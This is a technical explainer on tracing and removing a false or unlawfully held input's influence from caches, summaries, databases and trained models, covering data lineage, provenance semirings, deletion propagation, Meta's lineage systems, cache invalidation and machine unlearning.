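# Tracing and Removing a Bad Input's Influence from Caches, Summaries and Trained Models

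## What it means to remove an input's influence

Computer systems make new data from the data they receive. A repair bill goes into a monthly average, a message goes into a summary, and a web page becomes one of the examples used to train an AI model. Sometimes the operator later finds that the bill was false, that an attacker planted the message, or that the law did not allow the company to keep the page. Deleting the original does not change the average, the summary or the model. To remove the influence of a bad input, whether a record, document, message or training example, the operator also has to deal with whatever the system made from it.

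*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) treats removing data's influence as a problem about whole systems. Raw data passes through computations into backups, statistics, models and predictions, some of which feed further computations. Cao and Yang called this whole network the data's lineage. They wanted systems to forget data for privacy, for security and to spare users annoyance. For example, a member of their lab lent a laptop to a friend who searched for a television quiz show, and the owner's phone kept showing news about the show even after the owner had deleted the search. They proposed systems that track lineage closely enough to reverse a deleted item's effects, so that later operations run "as if the data had never existed". They used the name machine unlearning for one of the hardest parts, reversing the effects on a trained model.

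European data-protection law adds a legal motive, since it lets people demand that their personal data be erased. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether this right extends to models trained on the data is still in dispute.

### How one false note spreads

Suppose a company keeps 50 notes on machine repairs, each stating a cost. Forty-nine are true, and their costs average 100. The fiftieth falsely states a cost of 590. Software reads the notes and writes the average cost, 109.8, and the maximum, 590, into a table.

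A cache stores finished results so that a system can return them without repeating the work. It stores each result under a key, usually the request that produced it, and returns the stored copy when the same request comes in again. Web caches mostly hold successful responses, though the RFC Editor's *HTTP Caching* standard says they may also hold redirects and "not found" replies. The company's help desk has cached 40 answers about repair costs, all based on the table, and correcting the table does not by itself change those answers.

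A language model also wrote a digest of all 50 notes. The company's AI assistant read the digest and saved 6 entries in its memory, a store of text, kept outside the model, that software feeds back to it in later conversations.

Such software often uses embeddings to find the right entry. An embedding is a list of numbers, commonly several hundred or more, that a model computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes the embedding of a new question and fetches the stored texts with the closest embeddings. Embeddings need their own deletion procedure. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a search index can keep a text's embedding after someone deletes or replaces the text.

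The company also trains models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and a large language model has billions of them. Training spreads the effect of each example over many weights, and each weight reflects many examples. No row in the model holds the repair note, which is why Bogen and colleagues say that deleting from a model is unlike deleting from a database.

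Gradient descent is the usual way of setting the weights. Software runs a small batch of examples through the model and measures the error of the outputs as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

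where η is the step size. The next batch starts from the new weights. An example that alters step 1,000 therefore alters the starting point of step 1,001 and, through it, potentially every later step. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, a survey of the field, list this as one obstacle to isolating an example's effect and randomness as another. Training usually involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights.

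Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The company fine-tunes a model, A, on 20,000 examples, 3 of which came from the false note. It then has A write 100,000 new examples and trains a second model, B, on those. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, with A as the teacher and B as the student. B is never trained on the note itself, and perhaps none of the 100,000 examples mentions it.

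### The derivation graph and its closure

Each of these products is a derived artifact, meaning something a system made using the input, either directly or through other artifacts. A derivation graph has a node for every artifact and an edge from each artifact to every artifact made using it. The closure of an input is everything reachable from it by following the edges. Excluding embeddings, the false note's closure contains 100,054 artifacts: two table figures, 40 cached answers, the digest, 6 memory entries, 3 fine-tuning examples, model A, the 100,000 examples A wrote, and model B.

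Following the edges matters because an input can influence messages the model writes without seeing it. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, describes a chat in which the model sees only the five latest messages. The user reveals in message 1 that they live in Paris. Message 1 is out of view when the model writes message 8, but message 8 still contains information about where the user lives, because the model wrote it with message 4 in view and wrote message 4 with message 1 in view. Ohrimenko's deletion rule therefore covers a message, everything the model wrote with that message in its context, everything it wrote with those replies in its context, and so on.

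A closure computed this way may well be too large. An edge records that one artifact went into another, even if it made no difference to the result. Many of A's 100,000 examples might be exactly the same if the note had never existed.

The set of descendants found from the graph may also be too small, because the graph contains only the dependencies that somebody recorded. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that modify themselves, defines recovery in terms of the descendants an operator has discovered, so undiscovered ones stay in use. Guy and Boonthum-Denecke (2026), in *Forgetting by Design*, name some likely examples, including checkpoints saved partway through training, preprocessing outputs and batch logs. Users can also create links that are very hard to track. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right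 to be Forgotten*, imagine a service that computes a pseudonym from each user's real name by a secret, reversible rule. A user opens a second account, gives the pseudonym as their name, and has the first account deleted. The service can still work out the real name from the second account.

### Four jobs

Cleaning up after the note involves four jobs. The first is to find the artifacts it affected. The second is to withdraw them from use, for example by clearing the 40 cached answers or taking model A out of service. The third is to build replacements that do not depend on the note. The last is to check that the note's influence is gone.

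Completing one of these jobs does not complete the next. Ohrimenko's rule finds and withdraws the affected messages but rebuilds nothing. The history keeps every unaffected message and loses the rest, including replies the user would have received in some form even without mentioning Paris. The company, in turn, might rebuild the table promptly but keep serving all 40 cached answers because it never looked for them.

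Four main technologies each cover part of this work. Data lineage, also called provenance, is a record of which sources went into each artifact, and it is used to find affected tables, caches, summaries and files. Training-data attribution works at a finer level inside a model and estimates how the model's behaviour depends on particular training examples. Cache invalidation withdraws a stored result by marking it unusable, and the result is then rebuilt wherever the system can recompute it on demand. Machine unlearning rebuilds a trained model by changing it so that it resembles one trained without certain examples, called the forget set. The remaining examples are called the retained data. None of the four can fully check that the influence is gone. Lineage can confirm that nothing recorded as derived from the input, directly or indirectly, is still in use, and some unlearning methods come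 with a proof, but otherwise somebody has to run tests.

### Deleting, hiding and removing

Information can remain available even after its source has been completely deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant a private code, which the assistant repeats in a summary. The user then deletes the original message, but the summary is still readable in the next session.

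A value deleted from a database can sometimes still be inferred from the data that remains. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, distinguish logical deletion, after which a value no longer appears in query results, from physical deletion, after which its bytes are gone from storage. In their example, an employee wants a salary band erased. Neither kind of deletion is enough, because pay follows job level and the table still shows the employee's level and the salary bands of colleagues at the same level.

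Hiding targets a system's outputs. The company could put a filter on model A that blocks any answer containing "590", or train A to decline questions about repair costs. The filter leaves the weights unchanged. Refusal training changes them to alter A's answers, but nothing in the procedure makes A match the model it would have been without the 3 examples. A might still overestimate repair costs in general, and B would be unaffected by either method. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop calling such methods unlearning. Their example is a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the only test is whether the model still answers those problems, a model that refuses will pass, even though it keeps any general mathematical skill it gained from the solutions.

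Removal concerns what caused the system's present state, so it can succeed even if the system still produces unwanted content. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without a particular phone number might still generate that number because it has learned from other phone numbers. Similarly, they note that a model retrained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still draw something similar to the character. An answer containing 590 therefore doesn't show whether the false note still influences the system, since a model that never processed the note might produce the same figure by coincidence.

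### The never-exposed twin

The test of whether an input's influence has been removed is how the system compares with its never-exposed twin, the system as it would now be had the input never arrived. Completeness is the extent to which a removal reaches every affected artifact and every effect within each artifact. The more complete the removal, the closer the system comes to its twin.

| Artifact | With the false note | In the never-exposed twin |
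|---|---|---|
| Average and maximum | 109.8 and 590 | 100 and the highest of the 49 true costs |
| Cached answers | 40, based on those figures | Answers based on the twin's figures |
| Digest | Covers 50 notes | Covers 49 notes |
| Assistant's memory | Includes 6 entries derived from the false note | Whatever the assistant would have saved from the other digest |
| Model A | Fine-tuned on 20,000 examples | Fine-tuned on the other 19,997 |
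| Model B | Trained on 100,000 examples written by A | Trained on 100,000 examples written by the twin's A |

Researchers in several fields use some form of this comparison. In machine learning, the twin is a model retrained from scratch on the retained data. For databases, Chakraborty and colleagues propose restoring the limits on what an observer could infer before the value was added, so anything the observer could have guessed anyway can remain. For a running assistant, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, require behaviour indistinguishable from that of a "twin agent that never observed the target" and prove that one method achieves this under stated conditions.

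Garg and colleagues, who are cryptographers, give the most general definition. They compare a real world, in which a user sends data to a collector and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world in which the user never sends it. The comparison covers the collector's memory and everything the outside world has received from the collector. This standard is demanding because even the gap left by a deleted file can reveal the file's size when files are stored side by side, and the ideal world has no such gap. A collector that has passed the data to a third party cannot meet the standard alone because it cannot recall the copy. For that case, they offer a weaker definition that requires the collector to forward the deletion request.

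The twin is only as well defined as the input. If the false note had never arrived, the company might hold 49 notes, or 50 with a true one in its place. The table uses 49 because "never arrived" doesn't specify a replacement. The choice is harder for broader targets. Bogen and colleagues raise a question no algorithm can answer, which is whether a model "without Spiderman" should also go without photographs of people in Spiderman costumes.

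### Three strengths of guarantee

Under an exact guarantee, the system ends up in the same state as the twin that never received the bad input. Recomputing the average from the 49 true notes gives 100, which meets this guarantee. When training involves chance, there is no single twin to match, so Yoon and colleagues define unlearning as exact if it produces each possible model with exactly the same probability as retraining on the retained data.

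A statistical guarantee promises a state within a stated distance of the twin's. The definition that Garg and colleagues use runs as follows. Let D be any procedure that examines a system and answers 1 or 0. Then for every D,

|Pr[D(cleaned system) = 1] − Pr[D(twin) = 1]| ≤ ε

If ε is 0.01, the probability that any given test outputs 1 differs by at most one percentage point between the cleaned system and the twin. Yoon and colleagues' definition requires ε to be vanishingly small. Certified unlearning usually relies on a related pair of numbers, (ε, δ). Interpreting either measure requires knowing what is being compared, and Yoon and colleagues allow the comparison to apply to a model's weights or to its behaviour on a chosen range of prompts.

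A behavioural guarantee means that chosen tests find no difference between the cleaned system and the twin. Cao and Yang measured completeness this way, as the percentage of test inputs for which the unlearned system and a retrained one gave the same prediction, right or wrong. Saleh and colleagues run two matched agents for each invented secret. One receives the secret and later has the source record deleted, while the other, the twin, never receives it. They then ask both agents for the secret. If only the exposed agent can supply it, guessing does not explain the answer.

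Tests of this kind detect only the influence that their questions elicit and their scoring counts. Saleh and colleagues' official score counts a recovery only when the exact secret appears in one specified field of the reply. A reply that reveals the secret in the surrounding prose scores zero, and they caution against reading a zero as proof that the agent disclosed nothing. Tests without a twin are weaker still. Yoon and colleagues object to benchmarks that reward a model simply for failing to answer questions about the forget set. A retrained twin would probably get some of those questions partly right, so a model that refuses them all can score better than one that behaves more like the twin.

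## Data lineage: recording what was derived from what

Data lineage supplies the edges of the derivation graph at several levels of detail. A table-level edge records that a job read one table and wrote another. A column-level edge records which columns of the first table fed which columns of the second. A row-level edge links an output row to an input row it was derived from.

Finer lineage gives a smaller closure. Suppose the repair company's false note had the right cost but the wrong machine name. Table-level lineage would put the average cost in the note's closure, because the average comes from the table of notes. Column-level lineage would leave it out, since the average uses only the cost column. Row-level lineage would also leave out a report on March repairs if the note dates from June. The extra detail takes more storage and computing time, because the system has to keep a record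 for every row it writes.

### Where-, why- and how-provenance

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses the example of a small travel site to explain the main forms of fine-grained lineage. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists the tours they offer. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that runs boat tours. The result includes BayTours, which runs two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey.

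Where-provenance gives the cells the query copied a value from. The phone number in the answer came from the phone cell in BayTours' row of the agency table. Why-provenance gives sets of rows, called witnesses, each enough to put BayTours in the answer. One witness contains the agency row and the Santa Cruz tour row, and another contains the agency row and the Monterey tour row. Deleting either tour alone therefore leaves BayTours in the answer, while deleting the agency row removes it. How-provenance also records how the query combined the rows, including how many times it used each one.

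Where-provenance is of limited use for cleaning up after a bad input. An average has none, because the query computed it rather than copying it from a cell. Where-provenance also depends on how a programmer wrote the query. Taking the agency's name from the agency table or from the tour table gives the same answer but different where-provenance.

### Deleting a row by setting its symbol to zero

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) expresses how-provenance as ordinary algebra. Each source row gets a symbol. When a query joins rows, their symbols are multiplied. When it can produce the same output row in several ways, the expressions for those ways are added, so every output row has a polynomial.

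Their worked example runs as follows, with repair notes in place of its letters.

| Symbol | Machine | Part | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Press | Valve | Acme |
| r | Drill | Valve | Birch |
| s | Lathe | Motor | Birch |

The query uses two rules to list machines with suppliers. Rule A pairs the machine in one note with the supplier in any note about the same part, including the original note. Rule B takes the machine and supplier from a single note, once for every note that names that supplier. For the lathe and Birch, rule A uses note s twice, which gives s². Rule B pairs s with itself and with r, which gives s² + rs. The total is 2s² + rs.

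Now suppose note r is false. Deleting it means setting r to 0.

| Output row | Polynomial | With r = 0 | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, Acme | 2p² | 2p² | Yes |
| Press, Birch | pr | 0 | No |
| Drill, Acme | pr | 0 | No |
| Drill, Birch | 2r² + rs | 0 | No |
| Lathe, Birch | 2s² + rs | 2s² | Yes |

Running the query again on notes p and s gives the same two rows. Green and colleagues proved that substitution matches rerunning for every query built by selecting rows, dropping columns, joining tables and taking unions. A system that stored the polynomials can therefore use substitution to find the answer an identical system would give if it had never received the bad input, without rerunning the query.

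A plain list of contributing rows cannot show which results survive the removal of r. It gives r and s for both "Drill, Birch" and "Lathe, Birch", but only the lathe's row survives. Following every edge out of r, as a closure does, would withdraw both. Witness sets would separate the two rows, as the polynomials do, but the polynomials also show how many duplicates remain. With every symbol set to 1, they show that the lathe's row appears three times in a database that keeps duplicates, and twice without r. A later step that counts rows would therefore need correcting even though the lathe's row survives.

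Green and colleagues' polynomials have no subtraction, so they do not cover queries for what is absent. For example, deleting a repair note can add a row to a list of machines with no repair notes. The polynomials also do not handle averages. Deleting the false note does not remove the company's average, but the system has to recompute its value.

### Working back from a wrong output

Operators often notice a wrong row in a report before they know which source rows to delete to remove it. Database researchers call the problem of finding those source rows deletion propagation, and study it mainly for views, which are tables defined by a stored query.

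*On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) discusses a database in which one table assigns users to groups and another assigns files to groups. The view lists each user with every file they can reach. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (2016) works through a case of this kind, in which an administrator can remove Tom's access to file 3 only by taking either Tom or the file out of group 3. Taking Tom out also removes his access to file 1, and taking the file out also removes John's access to file 3. Joe's access to file 1 is easier to remove, because taking Joe out of group 1 changes nothing else in the view.

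Buneman and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a clean deletion exists is NP-hard for queries that join tables and then drop columns. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the size of the data. Once the query has dropped the group column, a row of the view may have many witnesses. The deletion has to break all of them, and it can break each one by removing any of its rows, so the number of combinations grows quickly. Queries that join and take unions are just as hard, while those without joins always allow a clean deletion that is quick to find. Most joins in practice match rows on a unique key, and Buneman and colleagues note that the problem is then tractable too.

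Later researchers have distinguished easy from hard queries more finely. Buneman and colleagues had classified queries by the operations used, while *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) describes results that classify them by structure. Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024), in *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*, write the task as an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle.

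The deletion with the fewest side effects may be the wrong one. If Tom belongs in group 3 and somebody put the file there by mistake, the file should be removed from the group, and John should lose access to it too. The structure of the query can narrow down which source row is false, but identifying that row takes evidence about the world.

### How systems capture lineage

Lineage usually has to combine records from many programs, and two published formats help with this. The World Wide Web Consortium issued PROV in 2013 to describe entities, activities and agents. In the repair company, the notes and the digest are entities, the run of the summarising program is an activity, and whoever is responsible for the run is an agent. The run "used" the notes and "generated" the digest. PROV has a separate relation for derivation, because a program that reads ten files and writes three may not have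 used every input for every output. In OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, a job sends an event when it starts or finishes. The event names the job, the particular run, and the datasets it read and wrote, and can include column-level detail. Both formats standardise how to record an edge, but an edge that no program reported will still be missing.

Programs can detect edges from declared job settings, database queries or source code, or by comparing the data that enters and leaves a running program. In 2025, Meta described a system that uses all of these methods to keep personal data within permitted uses. For example, Facebook Dating may use a person's stated religion to suggest matches, but Meta may not use it to personalise other products.

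To trace its data, Meta first had to list its tables, code and models and label what their fields contain. It has spent ten years cataloguing millions of these assets (Meta, 2025). For web code, it then uses static analysis, which traces possible paths of data through a program without running it. This can produce false alarms from code that never runs, so Meta also uses Privacy Probes, which sample real requests and compare the incoming data with the data the program writes to logs and databases.

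In its data warehouse, where jobs process large tables in batches, Meta logs and parses queries. Most are in SQL, the standard database language, and their text shows which columns they read and write. Some jobs log only the read or only the write, so Meta uses shared job identifiers to match reads with writes. For AI training, Meta reads the job's configuration, which lists the input dataset, the features and the resulting model.

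### The list that became a count

Meta gives three examples of what Privacy Probes find when religions enter a program and something comes out in a log.

| Value entering | Value logged | Match | Confidence in the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atheist" | "Atheist" | Exact | High |
| "Buddhist" | {metadata: {religion: Buddhist}} | Contained | High |
| {religions: ["Catholic", "Christian"]} | {count: 2} | None | Low |

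The count came from the list, but the two share no text. Meta keeps such unmatched pairs in a larger set for human reviewers, who may recognise that the output was derived from the input. That set pairs every input in a request with every output, so a request with 5 inputs and 8 outputs yields 40 pairs, many of them unrelated.

Like the count, most of the artifacts in the repair company's closure don't reproduce the input they came from. The average of 109.8 does not contain 590, a digest can convey a note without repeating its words, and neither an embedding nor a model's weights contain the text that shaped them. Comparing values will therefore miss nearly all of these artifacts. Their edges have to come from code, queries and job settings, which can show what a program read and wrote, however it transformed the data.

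Sampling can also miss flows. Meta does not give its sampling rate, but if the probes examined 1% of requests, the probability of missing a flow that occurred in only 50 requests would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

Developers then narrow the graph to the flows that matter for a given rule. They review each uncertain artifact and either confirm or exclude it. Excluding an artifact also drops everything downstream of it, which saves a lot of work, but a mistaken exclusion hides a whole branch of the graph. Meta relies partly on a separate runtime control, Policy Zones, to catch what this process misses.

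### What an edge to a model means

In Meta's Dating example, the configuration file links a table of training data and a feature called DATING_USER_RELIGION_SCORE to a ranking model. This link shows that somebody set up a training job with that table and feature as inputs. If the job ran, the model belongs in the closure of every row the job could read.

A lineage edge from a table to a model does not show that training used a particular row, since the job may have filtered or sampled the table. It also does not show how much, if at all, a row changed the model's behaviour, which training-data attribution tries to estimate. The graph covers only the company's own systems, so it will usually omit models that outsiders train on this model's outputs.

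An operator who finds one false row in a table of a million learns only that the model is suspect, because every row has the same edge to the model in the lineage graph. That is enough to take the model out of service or schedule retraining, but not to judge whether either is worthwhile.

In 2025 Meta also extended its lineage to generative AI, using its AI glasses as the example. A wearer's question passes through web servers to a language model, and data about the exchange may go on into logs, warehouse tables and the training of a later model. Meta records each of these transfers. For a call to a language model, it logs the saved version of the model used, the input and the output. For training, it links warehouse tables to the job and to the checkpoints the job saves. A shared software library gives each write the same identifying key as the reads that fed it, so the system can connect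 them without recognising the content. This deals with the {count: 2} problem wherever programs use the library, but an edge from a prompt to a response still covers everything in the prompt, relevant or not.

*Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) reports that Meta's data lineage graph has reached billions of edges. Meta keeps the graph compressed in memory, which also lets AI agents explore it interactively.

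A graph of this size is useful only if the labels on its nodes are right. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes how the company classifies its assets, which now include embeddings and datasets derived from other datasets. A field called "age" may hold a person's age or how long a cache can keep an entry. Fixed rules settle about 85% of cases. A language model handles the other 15%, using roughly 400 times as much computation, and people review the uncertain or high-risk ones.

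Mistakes at this stage affect everything that depends on the labels. Meta found that one classifier had high overall accuracy because it labeled almost everything non-sensitive, but it missed many examples of a rare sensitive category. The classifier also uses lineage as evidence. By tracing code and lineage, Meta stopped the cache field from being mistaken for personal data. A missing lineage edge can therefore lead to a wrong label, which can then lead a developer to exclude the artifact from review.

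### How often developers leave links out

Meta says it measures its lineage coverage but gives no figure. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study at Facebook, offers some evidence about a related problem, deleting data across the company's databases. The framework it describes follows references between stored objects, such as the link from a user to a photo. These references don't record what was derived from what, but deletion can likewise follow only the ones that developers have declared.

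For each type of edge, a developer specifies what happens when the object at its start is deleted. "Deep" also deletes the object at the other end. "Shallow" deletes only the edge. "Refcount" deletes the other object once no edges point to it.

During the framework's introduction at Instagram, developers could for a time add certain edge types without specifying any of this. Between April and July 2019, 40 developers added 70 such types and handled deletion for 14 of them (20%). That figure measures how often developers remembered deletion without enforcement. Because the framework later reminded them about the omissions, it doesn't show how much data the company failed to delete.

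Developers did far better once they had to choose an annotation. A senior privacy engineer reviewed 334 annotations submitted over four days in June 2019 and found that 326 of them, or 97.6%, were correct. This precision covers only the edges developers had declared, and leaves out undeclared references, such as a user's identifier in an ordinary text field. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues estimated that even at this precision, developers were introducing about two wrong annotations a day.

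The framework also predicts the right annotation from patterns in the stored data. If an edge and the object it points to are always created together, it predicts "deep". If many objects point to the same one, as when several users like a photo, it predicts "shallow". Cohn-Gordon and colleagues tested the predictions on 4,000 edge types, half deep and half shallow. The predictions it made matched the developers' choices 95.0% of the time (precision), and it recovered 74.8% of those choices overall (recall). For deep edges, where a miss can leave data behind, recall was only 60.7%.

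Both figures treat the developers' annotations as correct, so they measure agreement with developers, not how well the framework catches their mistakes. More direct evidence of that comes from 91 reports the framework produced in January 2020, which suggested "deep" where developers had chosen something else. Facebook's privacy team concluded that the developers had been wrong in 66 of these cases.

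Some of the omissions were serious. Developers building Facebook Dating reused an existing type of edge between a user and a mailbox, but did not update the code that deleted mailboxes. The framework flagged the omission during internal testing. If nobody had noticed, Facebook would have kept the private messages of people who closed their Dating accounts.

The framework does not cover the warehouse logs that feed analytics and machine learning, because data warehouses often have no practical way to find and delete a single record. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues list other options for these logs, including keeping the data only briefly and encrypting it with a key the company can later destroy.

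### Missing edges and excess edges

Affected artifacts that lineage misses stay in use. The recall of lineage, the share of affected artifacts it finds, therefore limits how complete any clean-up that relies on it can be. Garg and colleagues point out that their formal definition of deletion also requires lineage, since a company cannot delete a person's data without keeping track of where it uses that data.

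Small gaps add up along a chain. Suppose a model lies five steps from the false note and the system records each step with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The whole chain is on record with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so the operator would miss the model almost a quarter of the time. Over ten steps the probability falls to 0.60. A second, independent five-step path to the same model would raise the chance of finding it to about 0.95. In practice, though, gaps tend to occur together. If one system reports no lineage, every path through it is broken, and a gap close to the input hides everything further down.

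Measures that do not depend on lineage can avoid this limit. A rule that deletes all logs after 90 days also deletes the copies nobody traced, but it does not change a model trained on them before then.

The other response is to be cautious and treat every possible influence as real. Meta's Policy Zones work roughly this way, using information flow control, a security technique in which labels follow data as programs process it. In Meta's illustration, banana data may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not banana bread. If a program reads banana data and tries to write to an unlabelled log, Policy Zones flag the write. An engineer can then label the log, remove the write, or certify that no banana data reaches it. Once enforcement is on, the system blocks any unresolved flow, whereas lineage alone would only show where the data had gone.

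Under these rules, derived data must carry restrictions at least as strict as those on its sources. Meta found that labels then spread too far, a problem it calls label creep, because even an incidental read passes them on. For example, if 1% of tables carry a label and each new table draws on 10 existing ones at random, about 10% of the new tables will carry the label. If each table in the next layer draws on 10 of those at random, 63% of that layer will be labelled, and in the layer after that, more than 99.9%.

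Meta's remedy is reclassification, in which an engineer certifies that an output no longer contains the sensitive data, and the label stops passing to anything derived from it. If the engineer is wrong, the effect is the same as a missing edge in the lineage graph. Models also inherit labels, so a spam filter trained on messaging metadata carries the label for messaging data. Meta checks the training job as a whole rather than individual rows, so the label can't be used to identify which examples influenced the model.

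Excess edges do more harm when a system deletes along them automatically. In October 2019, Instagram developers reused a "deep" edge type for a photo-sharing feature. As a result, people who shared someone else's photo in a discussion thread could delete the original by deleting the thread. Users removed about 17,000 photos this way, some of them very popular, and Facebook had to restore them from its deletion logs. For a false input, it is safer to check or recompute the artifacts in a cautious closure than to delete them.

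### Values that surviving records give away

Even perfect lineage finds only data derived from an input, so it misses other data that reveals the input. In the salary example from Chakraborty and colleagues, the rows that reveal the deleted salary band belong to other employees and were not derived from it. Deleting the employee's own level too may not help, because managers supervise a narrow range of levels. Someone could still infer the level from the manager's name, and then the band from the level.

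A system could delete more cells to close these routes, but that destroys useful data, and the choice of cells can reveal information. Suppose team and job title predict the salary band only for band B3 and above. If the system blanks an employee's team and title to protect the band, an observer can infer that the band is probably B3 or higher.

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore want a guarantee that covers both the remaining data and the pattern of deletions. It would limit how far the two together can shift an observer's beliefs about the deleted value from a reference point, such as what the observer could infer before the company stored the value. This can be a stricter standard than the never-exposed twin. If the company has since hired more people at the same level, the twin would include their records, which make the band easier to guess.

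Chakraborty and colleagues propose a certificate, called a deletion attestation, that would list the parts of the system it covers. It would state when the storage engine physically erased the value and set a limit on what an observer could still learn, given a specified set of dependencies and of things the observer can see. Each database, cache or pipeline would issue its own attestation, and software would combine them into a claim about the whole system. How to combine them is still an open problem, and the proposal is a research agenda, not a working tool.

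Such a certificate would depend heavily on its list of dependencies. Let Σ be the dependencies on the list and Σ* all those that really hold. Chakraborty and colleagues split the leakage into two parts:

total leakage ≤ leakage through Σ + leakage through the rest of Σ*

The system can control the first part, but it has to estimate the second or report it as a remaining risk. Either part can grow after the deletion, when new records strengthen a weak pattern or a new model learns to predict the missing value from the remaining data. An attestation that was correct when issued could therefore become false even if nobody touches the deleted record.

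## Cache invalidation and recomputation

Once lineage has identified the artifacts that depend on a bad input, the easiest to fix are those the system can delete and recompute, such as the help desk's 40 cached answers. If the company corrects its table and clears the cache, the software will answer the next questions from the corrected figures, as the never-exposed twin would. But old values can return to a cache after someone clears it, and some results cannot be recomputed because their sources are gone.

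### Expiry times, invalidation and versioned keys

The simplest way to retire a cached result is to give it an expiry time. If the help desk's answers expire after an hour, every answer based on the old table will be out of use within an hour of the correction, and nobody has to work out which ones the false note affected. The delay can be longer when one cache fills from another. Two one-hour caches in a row can serve an old answer for almost two hours, unless the second counts the time the answer has already spent in the first.

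Lyerly, Pruett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skybridge* that expiry times make caches either keep outdated values too long or discard values that are still good. Engineers at Uber were tempted to lengthen expiry times so that the cache could answer more requests, which led it to serve more stale data.

Explicit invalidation is faster. Whoever changes the source data also specifies which cache entries to drop. *Scaling Memcache at Facebook* (Nishtala, Fugal and colleagues, 2013) describes a large system of this type. A web server that needs a value checks the cache first. If the value is missing, the server reads it from the database and stores a copy in the cache. A server that changes the database then sends the cache a request to delete the old copy. Facebook chose to delete entries instead of updating them because deleting twice has the same effect as deleting once, so a server can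 safely repeat the request.

Such messages do get lost, and a server may also crash after changing the data but before updating the cache, as Dropbox notes. Facebook's engineers therefore included the keys to delete in the database command that changed the data. A program on each database server read the log of completed commands, sent out the deletions, and could replay them from the log if they were lost. Only 4% of these deletions removed anything from the cache. The method still clears only the keys listed in the command, so if no programmer has linked the average repair cost to a cached answer about budgeting, correcting the average will not clear that answer.

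Versioned keys avoid the need for a message. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the hash. Suppose the help desk stores each answer under a key that combines the question with a hash of the table. Once the company corrects the table, new requests produce keys that don't match those of the old answers. Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2020) describe in *Build Systems à la Carte* how Bazel, a Google tool for compiling software, uses hashes this way. If the false note was the last to arrive, deleting it restores the table's earlier contents, so any answers cached from those contents become usable again.

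These methods don't necessarily erase the old value. An entry under an outdated key stays in storage until the system removes it to free space. Memcached, the program on which Facebook built its cache, can leave an expired entry in memory until somebody requests it. Facebook's version also kept deleted values for a short time and returned them, marked as stale, to applications that could tolerate old data. Returning stale data is sensible for a count of likes, but an operator removing a false or unlawfully held value would want to turn this feature off.

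### How an old value gets back in

A cache can process an invalidation correctly and still end up with the old value. For example, a server may read an average just before a company deletes a false note that contributed to it. If a network delay holds up the server's message, the cache may receive the old average after the invalidation and store it. Facebook prevented this with leases. A lease is a 64-bit token that the cache gives a server when a value is missing, and the server must present it when storing the value. Deleting the key cancels the token, so the cache rejects the late write.

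| Event | Database | Cache without leases | Cache with leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks the cache for the average | 109.8 | Empty | Empty, issues a token to A |
| A reads the average from the database | 109.8 | Empty | Empty |
| The company deletes the note and corrects the average | 100 | Empty | Empty |
| The invalidation reaches the cache | 100 | Empty, nothing to delete | Empty, cancels A's token |
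| A's delayed message arrives | 100 | Stores 109.8 | Rejects 109.8 |
| Server B asks for the average | 100 | Returns 109.8 | Issues a token to B, which reads and stores 100 |

Without leases or an expiry time, the cache could go on returning 109.8 indefinitely, because no further invalidation is due.

Leases also help when an operator clears a popular entry and many servers try to reload it at once. Facebook's cache issued at most one token per key every 10 seconds and told other servers to wait briefly and try again. For a set of keys prone to such surges, this cut the peak load on the database from 17,000 queries a second to 1,300.

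An alternative is to number the versions of each value so that an older one can't replace a newer one. Meta (2022) describes how this can fail. If the cache runs short of space and drops the newer value before the older one arrives, it loses the version number too and has nothing to compare the older value against. Meta also found a bug in which an unlucky sequence of reads left old data in the cache under the latest version number. The invalidation that should have fixed the entry hit a temporary error. The error-handling code would drop the entry only if its version number was out of date, so the old data stayed.

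Copying values between caches can also bring back a deleted value. When Facebook started a new group of cache servers, it filled them from a group already running, which might not yet have processed a recent deletion. The new group therefore rejected any value for a key for two seconds after deleting that key. If the deletion took longer than two seconds to reach the older group, the old value could still be copied into the new one.

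The correction can also arrive late. *WriteGuards* (Mao, Adya and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that move responsibility for a range of keys from one cache server to another. Suppose the first server sends the corrected average to the database, but the message stalls. A second server takes over the key, reads 109.8 and caches it. The correction then reaches the database, but the second server keeps returning 109.8. Delays this long do occur, and GitHub once reported network packets in transit for about 90 seconds. In *WriteGuards*, the new server registers a token in the database for its range of keys. The database then rejects writes carrying the previous server's token, so somebody has to resend the correction through the new server.

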